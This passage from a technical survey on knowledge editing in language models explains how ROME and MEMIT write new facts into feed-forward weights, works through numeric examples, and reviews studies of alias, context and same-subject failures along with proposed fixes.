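$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\ 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

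The same key now retrieves $\hat{W}k_* = (1, 4)$, as intended.

A different country with the key $(2, -1)$ has a whitened similarity to $k_*$ of $0.5 \times 2 + 1 \times (-1) = 0$, so the edit leaves its output at $(1, 0)$. The similarity is zero even though the two keys have a cosine of 0.6, because their overlap lies along the first coordinate. Ordinary keys are large along that coordinate, according to $C$, so $C^{-1}$ discounts it. A country with the key $(2, 0)$ has a whitened similarity of 1, half the value for $k_*$, so it receives half the edit and its output moves from $(2, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$.

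### A value from one relation, attached to the whole entity

ROME's key identifies Slovenia whatever the question, but its value comes from one question about Slovenia. This mismatch explains much of how the edits behave. In any prompt that produces a similar key at "ia", Slovenia's last token, the edited layer adds the new component to the residual stream there, so in that sense the edit is stored with the entity.

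The component encodes much less than a revised description of the country. Gradient descent chose it to raise the probability of "Antarctica" after one prompt. The objective has no term for Slovenia's climate or the highest mountain on its continent, and only the "Slovenia is a" prompt helps preserve the model's other knowledge of the country. The consequences of the new fact should follow only if the component resembles what the model would compute for a place it really associates with Antarctica.

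Text samples in the ROME paper illustrate both possibilities. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL continued a sentence about the island's surroundings with Loch Lomond, a Scottish lake the edit had not mentioned. After another edit made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this second result essence drift, and they observed less of it in GPT-J. They picked these examples by hand, so they do not show how common either outcome is.

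The researchers also compared ROME with fine-tuning the attention weights of layer 33, where tracing had found strong attention effects near the end of the prompt. Both edits were meant to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, and both edited models completed the original sentence with "Rome". Given "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the model with edited attention generated text that described the tower as a symbol of France and mentioned Paris, while the text from ROME's model described it as the symbol of Rome. One would expect this difference if ROME's edit makes the model add the fact at the entity's name, while the effect of the attention edit depends on the wording of the prompt.

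ROME's paraphrase results are strong by the paper's own measure. After editing on CounterFact, GPT-2 XL gave the new object a higher probability than the true one in 96.4% of reworded prompts. This criterion is lenient, since the new object only has to be more likely than one alternative. For neighbouring subjects, the true object remained more likely in 75.4% of prompts, compared with 78.1% before editing.

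### How MEMIT handles many facts

Applying ROME repeatedly works for about ten facts and begins to degrade the model by about 32. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore developed MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once. It drops ROME's exact constraint and minimises one total squared error over the old associations and the new ones. For a single layer, the resulting change to the matrix is

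$$\Delta = R K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, the columns of $R$ are the differences between the desired and current outputs, and $C_0$ is a scaled covariance of ordinary keys. A larger $C_0$ makes the edit change the old associations less.

Because of this compromise, when MEMIT stores a single new fact with key $k$, it writes only a share $s/(1+s)$ of the desired change, where $s = k^T C_0^{-1} k$. In the worked example, with $C_0 = C$, $s = 2$, so the layer would write two-thirds of the change, while ROME writes all of it. Meng and colleagues say the softer constraint is probably why ROME generalises better than MEMIT when there are few edits.

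MEMIT also spreads each fact over several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, gradient descent finds a vector $z$ that the hidden state at the subject's last token should reach by layer 8. As in ROME, the search uses one prompt for the relation, preceded by random prefixes. MEMIT then works upwards from layer 3. At each layer $l$ it calculates the remaining gap between $z$ and the layer-8 state $h^8$, and adds to that layer's target output

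$$r^l = \frac{z - h^8}{8 - l + 1}$$

The edit to layer 3 therefore closes one-sixth of the gap, the edit to layer 4 closes one-fifth of what remains, and the edit to layer 8 closes all of the rest. Because changing one layer alters the activations above it, MEMIT recalculates the keys and the gap before moving up. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), which uses MEMIT as its representative locate-then-edit method, also describes the hidden state at the subject's last token as carrying the new association by the last edited layer.

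After 10,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT in GPT-J, the new object was more likely than the true one for 98.9% of the original prompts and 88.6% of paraphrases. The true object was more likely for 73.7% of prompts about neighbouring subjects, down from 83.5% in the unedited model. ROME, applied 10,000 times in sequence, scored about 50% on all three tests.

### Two facts about one subject

These scores come from CounterFact, which has only 1.1 facts per subject on average, so it rarely tests what happens when an editor changes several facts about the same entity. MEMIT's filter for conflicting requests rejects a pair of edits only if they give different objects for the same subject and relation, so a batch can contain both "John Smith now plays basketball" and "John Smith comes from England".

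Both facts have the same key, because MEMIT calculates keys from text that ends with the subject's name. Their values differ, because gradient descent found each one through a different prompt. A matrix gives a single output for a given key, so no change to $W$ can store both values exactly. If $n$ facts share the key $k$, MEMIT's formula for one layer gives

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \frac{ns}{1+ns}\,\bar{r}$$

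where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the $n$ desired changes. Suppose that a second fact about Slovenia requires the output $(5, 0)$ in the worked example. The two desired changes are $(-2, 4)$ and $(2, 0)$, which average $(0, 2)$. The layer writes four-fifths of that average, and the output becomes $(3, 1.6)$. The number favouring Antarctica is now 1.6, well short of the 4 that the first edit required.

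ROME fails differently because it inserts facts one at a time. A second edit with the same key makes the matrix return exactly the second value, so the first fact remains only to the extent that the second value preserves it.

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, measured the effect with two sets of invented facts that had the same relations and objects. One set used a different subject for every fact, and the other used only "John Smith". As the batch grew, MEMIT's success rate barely changed with different subjects, but with a single subject it dropped sharply at two facts and was below 50% at ten. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they also varied how similar the subjects were and found that success fell as the average distance between the keys shrank.

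Their remedy, MEMIT-Merge, optimises a single value for all the facts about a subject, so the editor no longer has to fit conflicting values to one key. According to Dong and colleagues, it keeps success above 90% when MEMIT's rate falls to about half. Batches of 100 facts were harder:

| Success rate with 100 edits | MEMIT, 100 subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
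| GPT-J-6B | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99% | 31% | 67% |

The improvement shows that one vector can carry several new facts about an entity if the editor optimises them together. Something still limits how many facts the vector can hold, or how well gradient descent can find it. On paraphrases of the same-subject facts, MEMIT-Merge reached only 32–44%. The experiment also used only one subject, "John Smith", which is a weakness because the name is very common and may not correspond to any particular person in the model.

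Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, found the same problem with a wider range of subjects. Their benchmark, S²RKE, covers 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each. They tested six editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B. ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a variant of MEMIT, performed much worse when all the edits shared a subject. The other three, including fine-tuning and MEND, showed little difference, but they were less effective overall, so their scores had less room to fall.

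Duan and colleagues made a sequence of edits in which the last edit had either the same subject as the first or a different one. When the subjects matched, the first fact scored much lower at the end of the sequence. In a separate test with MEMIT on GPT-J, the keys for two facts about one subject had a cosine similarity close to 1. The interference is evidence that the key identifies the entity, because facts about John Smith's sport and his country would not interfere in this way if the keys also depended strongly on the relation.

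### Does a successful edit show where the original fact was?

When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, it worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where causal tracing had also found strong effects. ROME's success there seemed to confirm the storage hypothesis, but both results are averages over many facts. If tracing locates a fact, it should also predict which layer is best for editing that particular fact.

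Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with ROME's success there. They measured success on the edited prompt, as the rise in the new object's probability divided by the largest possible rise. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J when layers are counted from one, and close to zero at most other layers. Edits within the range of layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit still changed many facts that tracing placed outside that range.

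Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict editing success across layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. But ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain, and much of the layer effect probably reflects the failure at the last layer. They repeated the analysis with MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and with other tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

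Hase and colleagues' explanation is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. A large enough addition in one layer can then override what other layers contributed. This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but it leaves no reason to use tracing to choose among them. The choice of token is less affected, because Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of the subject's last token and that ROME works better there on average than at other tokens.

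Wang and Veitch (2025) raise a more general objection in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They adapted methods for aligning language models to find the optimal edit to a model's internal representations at a chosen location. In one example, optimal edits at random locations were as effective as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful local edit provides little or no evidence that the location originally encoded the behaviour. Their edits change representations rather than feed-forward weights, so the result doesn't transfer directly to ROME. But ROME also finds its value vector by optimisation, which could succeed in many places.

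The two objections weaken the inference that the original fact was stored where ROME writes the new one. They don't change where ROME writes the new fact, since the formula fixes the position of the key.

### What an edited model computes

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, examined models after editing instead of tracing the original fact beforehand. They compared ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. For each attention and feed-forward layer, they calculated how much adding its output to the residual stream changed the log-probabilities of the old and new objects, both before and after the edit. They used about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method.

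In successful edits, most of the additional support for the new object came from attention in the middle and late layers. Feed-forward layers added little support for it in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in LLaMA2-7B. Attention and feed-forward layers both helped suppress the old object. These results are what we would expect if ROME and MEMIT edits work through the enrichment pathway.

But the same pattern appeared with IKE, which changes no weights. Cao and colleagues also measured contributions only at the prompt's last token, so they can show that attention delivers the new object there, but not whether it came from the subject's vector or elsewhere. The results are therefore consistent with storage at the entity's name but are not specific evidence for it.

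The same study also tested ROME on a sample of 120 RippleEdits edits, adding to the disputed scores from the previous section. ROME answered 53% of alias queries in GPT-2 XL and 73% in LLaMA2-7B, lower than Cohen and colleagues reported. On questions where the edited entity is the bridge, it scored 0% and 4%, respectively, compared with 22% and 20% when the model had to continue from the new object. This supports He and colleagues' finding that ROME's edits rarely carry over to bridge questions.

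Cao and colleagues used their results to design MEGA, which adjusts activations in the middle and late layers while the model runs, instead of changing the weights. It learns the adjustment from hidden states at the last token of the prompt. MEGA scored 45% on bridge questions in GPT-2 XL and 25% in LLaMA2-7B, well above ROME. This advantage may arise because an intervention late in the prompt can act after the model has identified the bridge entity. However, MEGA's training data for each edit included ten prompts about logical implications of the new fact, so some of the gain may come from training on similar questions.

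## Why do edits miss aliases, rephrasings and long contexts?

ROME computes one key for an entity's name and makes the edited layer return the new value for that key. The edit works on a later question only if the model produces a similar key when it processes the name. An alias can change the key, and so can different text before the same name.

### How much of an edit reaches a different key

For its own key $k_*$, a ROME edit changes the layer's output by $d = v_* - Wk_*$. By the update formula, a query with any other key $k$ receives the fraction

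$$f(k) = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

of that change. Since $f(k)$ is a single number, every query receives the same vector $d$, and only the amount differs. The fraction can exceed 1 if a key is longer than $k_*$ in the relevant direction. It can also be negative, in which case the edit pushes the query away from the new answer. MEMIT's softer constraint shrinks the whole change, but for a single fact in a single layer an alias still gets $f(k)$ times as much as the original name.

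Take the two-number example again, where the first number favours "Europe" and the second "Antarctica". The key for "Slovenia" was $(2, 1)$, the layer returned $(3, 0)$ for it before the edit, and the required change was $(-2, 4)$. Suppose that "Republic of Slovenia" produces the key $(4.4, -1.4)$. Before the edit, the layer returns $(3, 0)$ for this key too, so it associates both names equally with Europe. The whitened similarity of the two keys is $0.5 \times 4.4 + 1 \times (-1.4) = 0.8$. Dividing by 2, the similarity of $k_*$ to itself, gives a fraction of 0.4, and the output for the alias becomes

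$$(3, 0) + 0.4 \times (-2, 4) = (2.2, 1.6)$$

The first number is still larger, so the model gives the old answer. Two names can retrieve the same old fact but not the same new one, because the original matrix learned a response to both keys, while the edit's effect on the second key depends on how much it overlaps with the first. The ordinary cosine similarity between these two keys is 0.72, which would hide the problem.

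For a query that started at $(3, 0)$, the output after the edit is $(3 - 2f,\ 4f)$, so "Antarctica" wins only if the fraction $f$ is above 0.5. A stronger edit, with a change of $(-2, 8)$, would lower this threshold to 0.3, and the alias would work. But the neighbouring country with the key $(2, 0)$ already receives half of the original change, which is enough for the model to place it in Antarctica while still placing the Republic of Slovenia in Europe. Doubling the new component would make the error about the neighbour worse.

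### How similar the keys must be

Yan and colleagues turn this tension into two bounds. They simplify the model by assuming that one attention layer carries the edited output to the final prediction, and that a query retrieves the new value $v_*$ multiplied by its whitened similarity $\beta = k^T C^{-1} k_*$. Every key that stands for the edited entity then needs a similarity of at least

$$\beta_{\min} = \frac{\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2}{\|(w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}})^T W_V\|\,\|v_*\|}$$

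and for every unrelated key the size of $\beta$ should stay below

$$\beta_{\max} = \frac{\epsilon_3}{\max_w \|w - w_{\text{new}}\|\,\|W_V\|\,\|v_*\|}$$

Here $w_{\text{new}}$ and $w_{\text{old}}$ are the vectors the model uses to score the new and old objects at its output, $w$ ranges over the vectors for all possible answers, and $W_V$ is the matrix that attention applies to the value. The old object leads by $\epsilon_1$ before the edit, and the new one should lead by $\epsilon_2$ afterwards. For an unrelated question, the correct answer leads the new object by $\epsilon_3$.

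The length of $v_*$ appears in both denominators, so doubling it halves both bounds. A longer $v_*$ therefore can't make an edit both robust and specific if some alias is less similar to the edited key than some unrelated name is. In the simplified model, a query below $\beta_{\min}$ must fail, but a query above $\beta_{\max}$ may still escape damage, depending on the directions of the vectors. Yan and colleagues also found that ROME's edited outputs in LLaMA-2 7B are much longer vectors than the outputs before editing, which would be expected if a large value has to compensate for weak matches.

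### What happens to the key when the name changes

The disagreement over alias scores in the older benchmarks left open whether aliases produce different keys. Yan and colleagues measured this in LLaMA-2 for 100 CounterFact facts, using the vectors that enter the second feed-forward matrix of layer 5 as keys. They tested ten rephrasings of each subject written by GPT-4o-mini, prompts preceded by 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text, and names with their tokens shuffled, so that "Sloven" and "ia" became "ia" and "Sloven". They divided each whitened similarity by the subject's similarity to itself, which makes the result comparable to $f(k)$.

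For rephrased and shuffled subjects, the similarity generally fell from 1.0 to below 0.4, in some cases to the level of randomly chosen keys. Long contexts lowered it less, to between 0.2 and 0.9. A plot of the keys for "Slovenia" shows the same pattern, where some rephrasings lie close to the original name and others far from it, while a long context moves the key only slightly.

The researchers then edited 400 other CounterFact facts in Llama-2-7B, one at a time, and counted an edit as successful if the new object became the model's most probable answer. ROME scored 100% on the edited prompts, 61.0% with rephrased subjects, 13.0% with shuffled names and 89.8% in long contexts. MEMIT scored somewhat higher on the three altered prompt types, at 73.3%, 30.0% and 92.3% respectively. On ZsRE, ROME's scores were lower throughout: 92.1% on the edited prompts, 44.4% with rephrased subjects and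 68.2% in long contexts.

The shuffled names matter little, because "ia Sloven" isn't a name for anything, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody needs an edited model to recognise it. The result for rephrased subjects matters more, because it shows that an edit can work despite low similarity. Most rephrased subjects received less than 0.4 of the change in layer 5, yet the new answer won in about three-fifths of cases, so the threshold must often be lower than in the worked example. Yan and colleagues don't compare similarity with outcome for each query, which would show where the threshold lies. They also don't check whether LLaMA-2 already connected each rephrasing with the entity, so some failures may involve names that the model had barely learned, as suspected in the dispute between the older benchmarks.

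Together with the measured keys, these scores qualify the idea that ROME stores a fact with the entity. The model can retrieve the new value at the name without using the question, but the edit ties that value to a region of key space around one form of the name. Other forms also trigger it to the extent that the early layers already represent them in the same way.

### Names that match too well

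The same search through key space also revealed the opposite error, in which an unrelated token produces a key close to that of a CounterFact subject. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for such cases. For many subjects, the closest matches had whitened similarities above 2,500, far above the random baseline. The best match for Michael Jordan was a passage about basketball that ended with "Kobe", with a similarity of 3,898.8. The best match for the BMW Z3 was a passage that ended with "The Toyota Celica", and for the American football player Emmitt Smith it was a list of baseball players.

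These are the most extreme cases from a very large search, and their scores can't be converted into fractions of an edit because they are not normalised. The researchers also didn't edit a fact about Jordan and then ask the model about Kobe Bryant. But the matches do show that the early layers group names by the kind of thing they refer to, and an editor that uses those layers' vectors as keys will group names the same way.

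Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, traced part of this spillover to features that most names share, such as being a proper noun. They collected keys for 10,000 entities and split each key into a shared part and an entity-specific part using singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that capture most of a set of vectors. They then measured how much of an edit's effect came through the shared part, as the ratio $\|\Delta k_{\text{shared}}\|^2 / \|\Delta k\|^2$ in the first edited layer of LLaMA3. For prompts about neighbouring subjects, the shared part accounted for 68% of the effect with MEMIT and 81% with AlphaEdit, compared with 28% and 46% for the edited prompts.

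SUIT removes the shared part from the key before it calculates the weight change, and restricts the change in the value to two directions. This cut the shared contribution on neighbouring prompts to 2%. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA3 in batches of 100, SUIT preserved 74.2% of the answers about neighbouring subjects, compared with 28.2% for MEMIT and 31.0% for AlphaEdit. Its paraphrase score was 90.3%, compared with 74.0% for MEMIT and 88.7% for AlphaEdit. When the researchers removed a larger part of the key, specificity kept improving, but beyond a certain point the edits became less effective, as the two bounds imply.

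### The text in front of the name

Earlier attention layers mix preceding text into the vector at the name, so ROME averages its key over random prefixes. The averaged key represents the name in mid-text, and a prompt that begins with the name may produce a quite different key.

The difference is largest when the name is a single token at the very start. That token has nothing before it to attend to, and in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J its vectors lie far from those of later tokens. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), this peculiarity explains why a single ROME edit could ruin a whole model. ROME's published formula uses the averaged key everywhere, but its original code mixed the two kinds. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, write the implemented update as

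$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,\bar{k}^T C^{-1}}{\bar{k}^T C^{-1} k_o}$$

where $\bar{k}$ is the average over prefixes and $k_o$ is the key from the prompt without a prefix. The bare prompt still gets exactly the intended value. Any other key $k$ receives the fraction

$$\frac{\bar{k}^T C^{-1} k}{\bar{k}^T C^{-1} k_o}$$

of the change. If $\bar{k}$ and $k_o$ are alike, this is close to the intended fraction. If they have almost nothing in common, the denominator is close to zero and the fraction becomes enormous.

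Yang and colleagues found that the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits in GPT-2 XL and 0.04 for the edits that destroyed the model. If the averaged key's similarity to itself is about 10, as the ordinary edits suggest, the same name in the middle of a sentence would receive roughly 250 times the intended change. Even a key with very little similarity to the name would receive more than the full intended change. The worst of these edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 69 to over 26,000.

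In nearly all of the harmful edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single word at the start of the prompt. Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b largely avoid the problem because their tokenizers put a special marker at the start of every text, so the subject never comes first. When the researchers removed the marker, these models collapsed too.

Using the averaged key throughout stopped the collapse and kept GPT-2 XL's perplexity below 71. But for the same difficult subjects, the edit now worked on only 5.19% of the original prompts in GPT-2 XL, 30.59% in GPT-J and 18.65% in Llama2-7b. Those prompts produced the bare key, while the edit was stored under the averaged key, and this same mismatch had caused the collapse. When Yang and colleagues put a random prefix in front of each test prompt, success rose to 100%, 100% and 91.27%. The name and the question had not changed, so this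 is unusually direct evidence that a prompt with the wrong key can fail to retrieve a fact that is in the weights. The result applies to a small group of subjects chosen for being difficult, and in other cases the two keys are much closer.

Gupta and colleagues compared two consistent versions of ROME on 5,000 CounterFact facts. R-ROME uses the averaged key everywhere, and p-ROME uses the bare key. They scored the edits by the ROME paper's lenient criterion, which only compares the probabilities of the old and new objects.

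| GPT-J (%) | Original ROME | R-ROME | p-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate edits: edited prompt | 99.92 | 99.74 | 99.90 |
| Separate edits: paraphrases | 96.29 | 99.09 | 97.04 |
| Separate edits: neighbours | 75.80 | 80.62 | 80.00 |
| 5,000 edits in sequence: edited prompt | 62.43 | 97.92 | 99.94 |
| 5,000 edits in sequence: paraphrases | 59.12 | 96.23 | 94.05 |
| 5,000 edits in sequence: neighbours | 52.05 | 59.52 | 52.57 |

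The repair makes long sequences of edits possible, although damage to neighbouring facts still builds up. Averaging over prefixes also helps with paraphrases, most clearly in GPT-2 XL, where R-ROME scored 95.75% on separate edits and p-ROME scored 88.67%. But it did not help with aliases in Yan and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, where R-ROME scored 58.9% on rephrased subjects, slightly below the original ROME's 61.0%. The prefixes change only the text around a name, so the average contains no information about the entity's other names.

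### When the context contains the old answer

Preceding text can also make an edit fail without changing the key much. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, give the example of a model edited to say that Tim Cook works for Amazon. When a question about the iPhone comes first, "Apple" reappears in the later layers. Their benchmark, CHED, puts a sentence of up to 20 words before each edited CounterFact prompt. The sentence mentions the subject, the old object, the new object or something related to one of them. An edit counts as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens include the new object and leave out the old one.

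After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rates were:

| Sentence before the prompt | MEMIT | MEMIT with CoRE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Mentions the subject | 86.4% | 89.0% |
| Mentions the old object | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| Mentions something related to the old object | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| Mentions the new object | 93.6% | 95.1% |

In a separate test with a shorter output window, random sentences did less harm than sentences with words related to the old object (92.4% against 86.5%). The content of the context therefore matters more than its presence. The measure exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a model may repeat "basketball" when the word appears in the context, and a single repetition counts as a failure. The unedited model likewise "succeeded" in 40.1% of cases when the sentence mentioned the new object.

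Key mismatch alone doesn't explain this pattern. Attention at the end of the prompt can read the context without going through the entity's name, and the related word drew more attention than any other word in the sentence more often than chance. An edit also leaves the old association in place and adds a change meant to outweigh it. A sentence that strengthens the old answer can therefore make the model return to it, even if the name still receives most of the change.

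CoRE, the remedy in the table, calculates keys and values using prefixes that contain the subject, the old object and the new object, instead of generic openings such as "Therefore". While searching for the value, it also penalises the squared distance between the hidden states that different prefixes produce. This helps most when the context is distracting, but almost half of the edits still fail when the context mentions the old object.

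Edits made from longer passages can have the opposite problem of depending on text that is missing from the prompt. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that models recall facts from late in an edited passage worse than facts from its beginning. Adding the original preceding text to the prompt almost restores the probability of the answer. The paper attributes this to the training objective, under which the model learns to predict each token from everything before it and so ties the fact to that text.

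### Teaching the model that two names share a key

If the early layers give aliases different keys, an editor can try to change the keys. Yan and colleagues' Robust Edit Pathway (REP) adds a small trained network, an adapter, just before the edited matrix. It replaces each token's key $k$ with

$$\hat{k} = k + g(k)\,p(k)$$

where $p(k)$ is a correction to the key and $g(k)$ is a gate, a single number for each token. At test time the adapter acts only if the gate exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.9. Otherwise the key goes through unchanged, which should protect text about other entities.

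Training pulls the keys of rephrased subjects, shuffled names and names in long contexts towards the key used for the edit. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left|\left(\frac{\hat{k}_s}{\|\hat{k}_s\|}\right)^T C^{-1}k_*\right| + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(\hat{k}_*, k_*)$$

The first term rewards whitened similarity between the adapted key $\hat{k}_s$ and the target $k_*$. It divides by the length of $\hat{k}_s$ because the adapter otherwise learned to lengthen the key without turning it towards the target. The second term, a mean squared error, keeps the edited key from moving. As written, the first term rewards negative similarity as much as positive similarity, although negative similarity would push the alias away from the new answer. Training takes ten steps per edit and does not use the new object.

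Yan and colleagues trained the adapter on half of the altered queries for each fact and kept the other half for testing. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they tried it with EMMET, which applies ROME's exact constraint to many facts at once.

| Llama-2-7B on CounterFact (%) | ROME | with REP | MEMIT | with REP | EMMET | with REP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased subjects, seen in training | 61.0 | 88.0 | 73.3 | 89.9 | 59.7 | 94.4 |
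| Rephrased subjects, unseen | 62.6 | 75.5 | 73.4 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 82.9 |
| Shuffled names, seen in training | 13.0 | 59.9 | 30.0 | 58.9 | 16.3 | 82.7 |
| Shuffled names, unseen | 13.7 | 28.7 | 32.0 | 45.2 | 16.5 | 42.5 |
| Long contexts, unseen | 89.8 | 91.3 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Paraphrased questions | 63.8 | 66.9 | 71.9 | 74.2 | 63.0 | 68.4 |
| Locality | 96.1 | 94.6 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 93.8 | 92.2 |

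With ROME, success rose by 27 points on rephrasings the adapter had seen and by about 13 on those it hadn't. The second figure better measures whether the fact is now tied to the entity, since the first partly reflects names the adapter has learned. Even the unseen names are a fairly easy test, because GPT-4o-mini produced them in response to the same request as the seen ones. Still, moving the keys without changing the value improved the answers, which is good evidence that mismatched keys caused many of the original failures.

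Paraphrased questions gained only 3.1 points with ROME. They keep the entity's name, so its key should need less correction, and most of these failures probably have another cause. One possible cause is the value, which ROME optimised for a single wording of the question. Later layers may process that value differently when the wording changes.

The damage to other facts varies by model. On Llama-2-7B, locality fell by no more than 1.6 points. On Qwen2-7B, it fell from 95.6% to 91.0% with ROME, from 90.3% to 81.8% with MEMIT and from 92.5% to 76.4% with EMMET, so the adapter seems to respond to unrelated names on that model. The experiments insert only one fact at a time. With many edits, the gate would have to distinguish many entities, as would any editor that keeps learned keys outside the original weights.

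### A good value that the weights fail to deliver

An edit can fail because the value vector would not produce the right answer even if the model received it in full, or because the weight change does not deliver that vector. *PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes for facts that change over time. After an update to the US presidency, for example, a model should name Trump as president in 2025 but still name Biden for 2023.

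One key can't easily hold two answers. In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the hidden states at the subject's last token under an old and a new date had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 in layers 4 to 8. For any weight change $\Delta W$, the outputs for the two dates can differ by at most

$$\|\Delta W k_{\text{new}} - \Delta W k_{\text{old}}\| \le \|\Delta W\|\,\|k_{\text{new}} - k_{\text{old}}\|$$

which is small if the keys nearly coincide. Huang and colleagues conclude that the edited layers can't tell the dates apart. That may be too strong, because a high cosine doesn't guarantee a high whitened similarity: multiplying by $C^{-1}$ can magnify a small difference. Niwa and colleagues also found that the subject's vector carries some information about the year, although they studied other models and prompts that always open with the year.

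PRISM Edit therefore looks for one value that works for every date and leaves the later layers to choose between answers. It minimises a weighted sum of the losses on prompts with the new date, the old date and no date, where the undated prompt should produce the current answer. It then writes the value into the feed-forward weights at the subject's last token, much as other locate-then-edit methods do. On a version of CounterFact with invented dates, LLaMA-3 edited with PRISM Edit gave both the current and the historical answer correctly for 82.4% of facts, compared with 46.8% for AlphaEdit. On real changes taken from Wikidata, PRISM Edit scored 37.4% and AlphaEdit 19.4%.

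The edited model got both dates right for 74 of 100 facts from the first dataset and failed on 26. To diagnose each failure, the researchers used activation patching to insert the optimised vector directly into the hidden state at the subject's last token, bypassing the weight change. In 25 of the 26 cases, the later layers then gave the right answer for both dates and for the prompt without a date. Those 25 failures therefore arose in the weight write, and only one came from a faulty value vector. Across all 100 facts, inserting the optimised vector directly worked for 98%, while a random vector of the same length worked for 2% and a vector optimised only for the new answer worked for 1%.

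The test rules out the value as the main cause of failure on these prompts. However, the method optimised the vector for these kinds of prompt, so the test doesn't show that the same value would work for an alias or a reworded question. In the failures, the historical answer was correct 69.2% of the time and the current answer 26.9%. A partial write would have this effect, since a query that receives too little of the change keeps its old answer. Huang and colleagues suggest three possible causes without separating them: approximation in the closed-form update, interference among the 100 facts written together, and too little difference between the two dates once the value is in the weights. Another possible cause is that a date in front of the name shifts the key away from the average used for the write. Comparing the keys of the 26 failures with those of the 74 successes would test this.

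## What changes when the edit is written away from the subject?

ROME and MEMIT write at the subject's last token, but their formulas don't require this. Every token produces a key in the edited layer, so they could also write at the end of the prompt. In "Slovenia belongs to which continent?", the key at the subject's last token, "ia", depends only on the name, while the key at the question mark can depend on every word. The most direct way to compare the two positions is to move the write from one to the other and keep the rest of the method unchanged.

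### The same editors at the question's last token

In *Everything Is Editable*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested ROME and MEMIT on KEBench, a benchmark of edits to single facts. They ran both editors as usual, then again without the step that locates the subject, so that both wrote at the last token of the question.

| Accuracy on KEBench (%) | Original question | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
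| ROME, subject's last token | 77.9 | 68.4 |
| ROME, question's last token | 44.1 | 23.6 |
| MEMIT, subject's last token | 74.8 | 64.3 |
| MEMIT, question's last token | 37.6 | 27.1 |

The edits worked less often at the new position, and their accuracy fell more when the questions were reworded. ROME's paraphrase accuracy was 88% of its accuracy on the original questions when it wrote at the subject, and 54% when it wrote at the end. For MEMIT, the ratio fell from 86% to 72%. The larger drop from rewording is expected given the recall pathway.

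The lower accuracy on the original questions is harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues don't name the model beside these scores, but it is probably LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the only model for which they report ROME's results elsewhere. ROME edited layer 7 of 32 and MEMIT edited layers 4 to 8, which are the defaults for editing at the subject. At these layers, attention may not yet have brought much information about Slovenia or continents to the question mark. The "Slovenia is a" prompt in ROME's objective also has no obvious use when the edit is made at a question mark.

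The researchers don't report retuning either editor for the new position, so the comparison uses settings meant for the old one. It also doesn't show whether the editors failed to find a good value or failed to make the edited weights produce it. Inserting the optimised vector directly, as Huang and colleagues did with PRISM Edit, would distinguish these failures.

### UnKE: one write for a whole passage

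Deng and colleagues wanted to edit free text, which may have no single subject to write at. One of their questions is about Charles Strachey's contributions to British politics and law, and the new answer is a full paragraph. More than 90% of the texts in their benchmark, UnKEBench, mention over five entities.

Their editor, UnKE, therefore writes at the question's last token. It first uses gradient descent to find a change $\delta$ to the hidden state there, after layer 7, that makes the model generate the whole passage $a$ in response to the question $q$:

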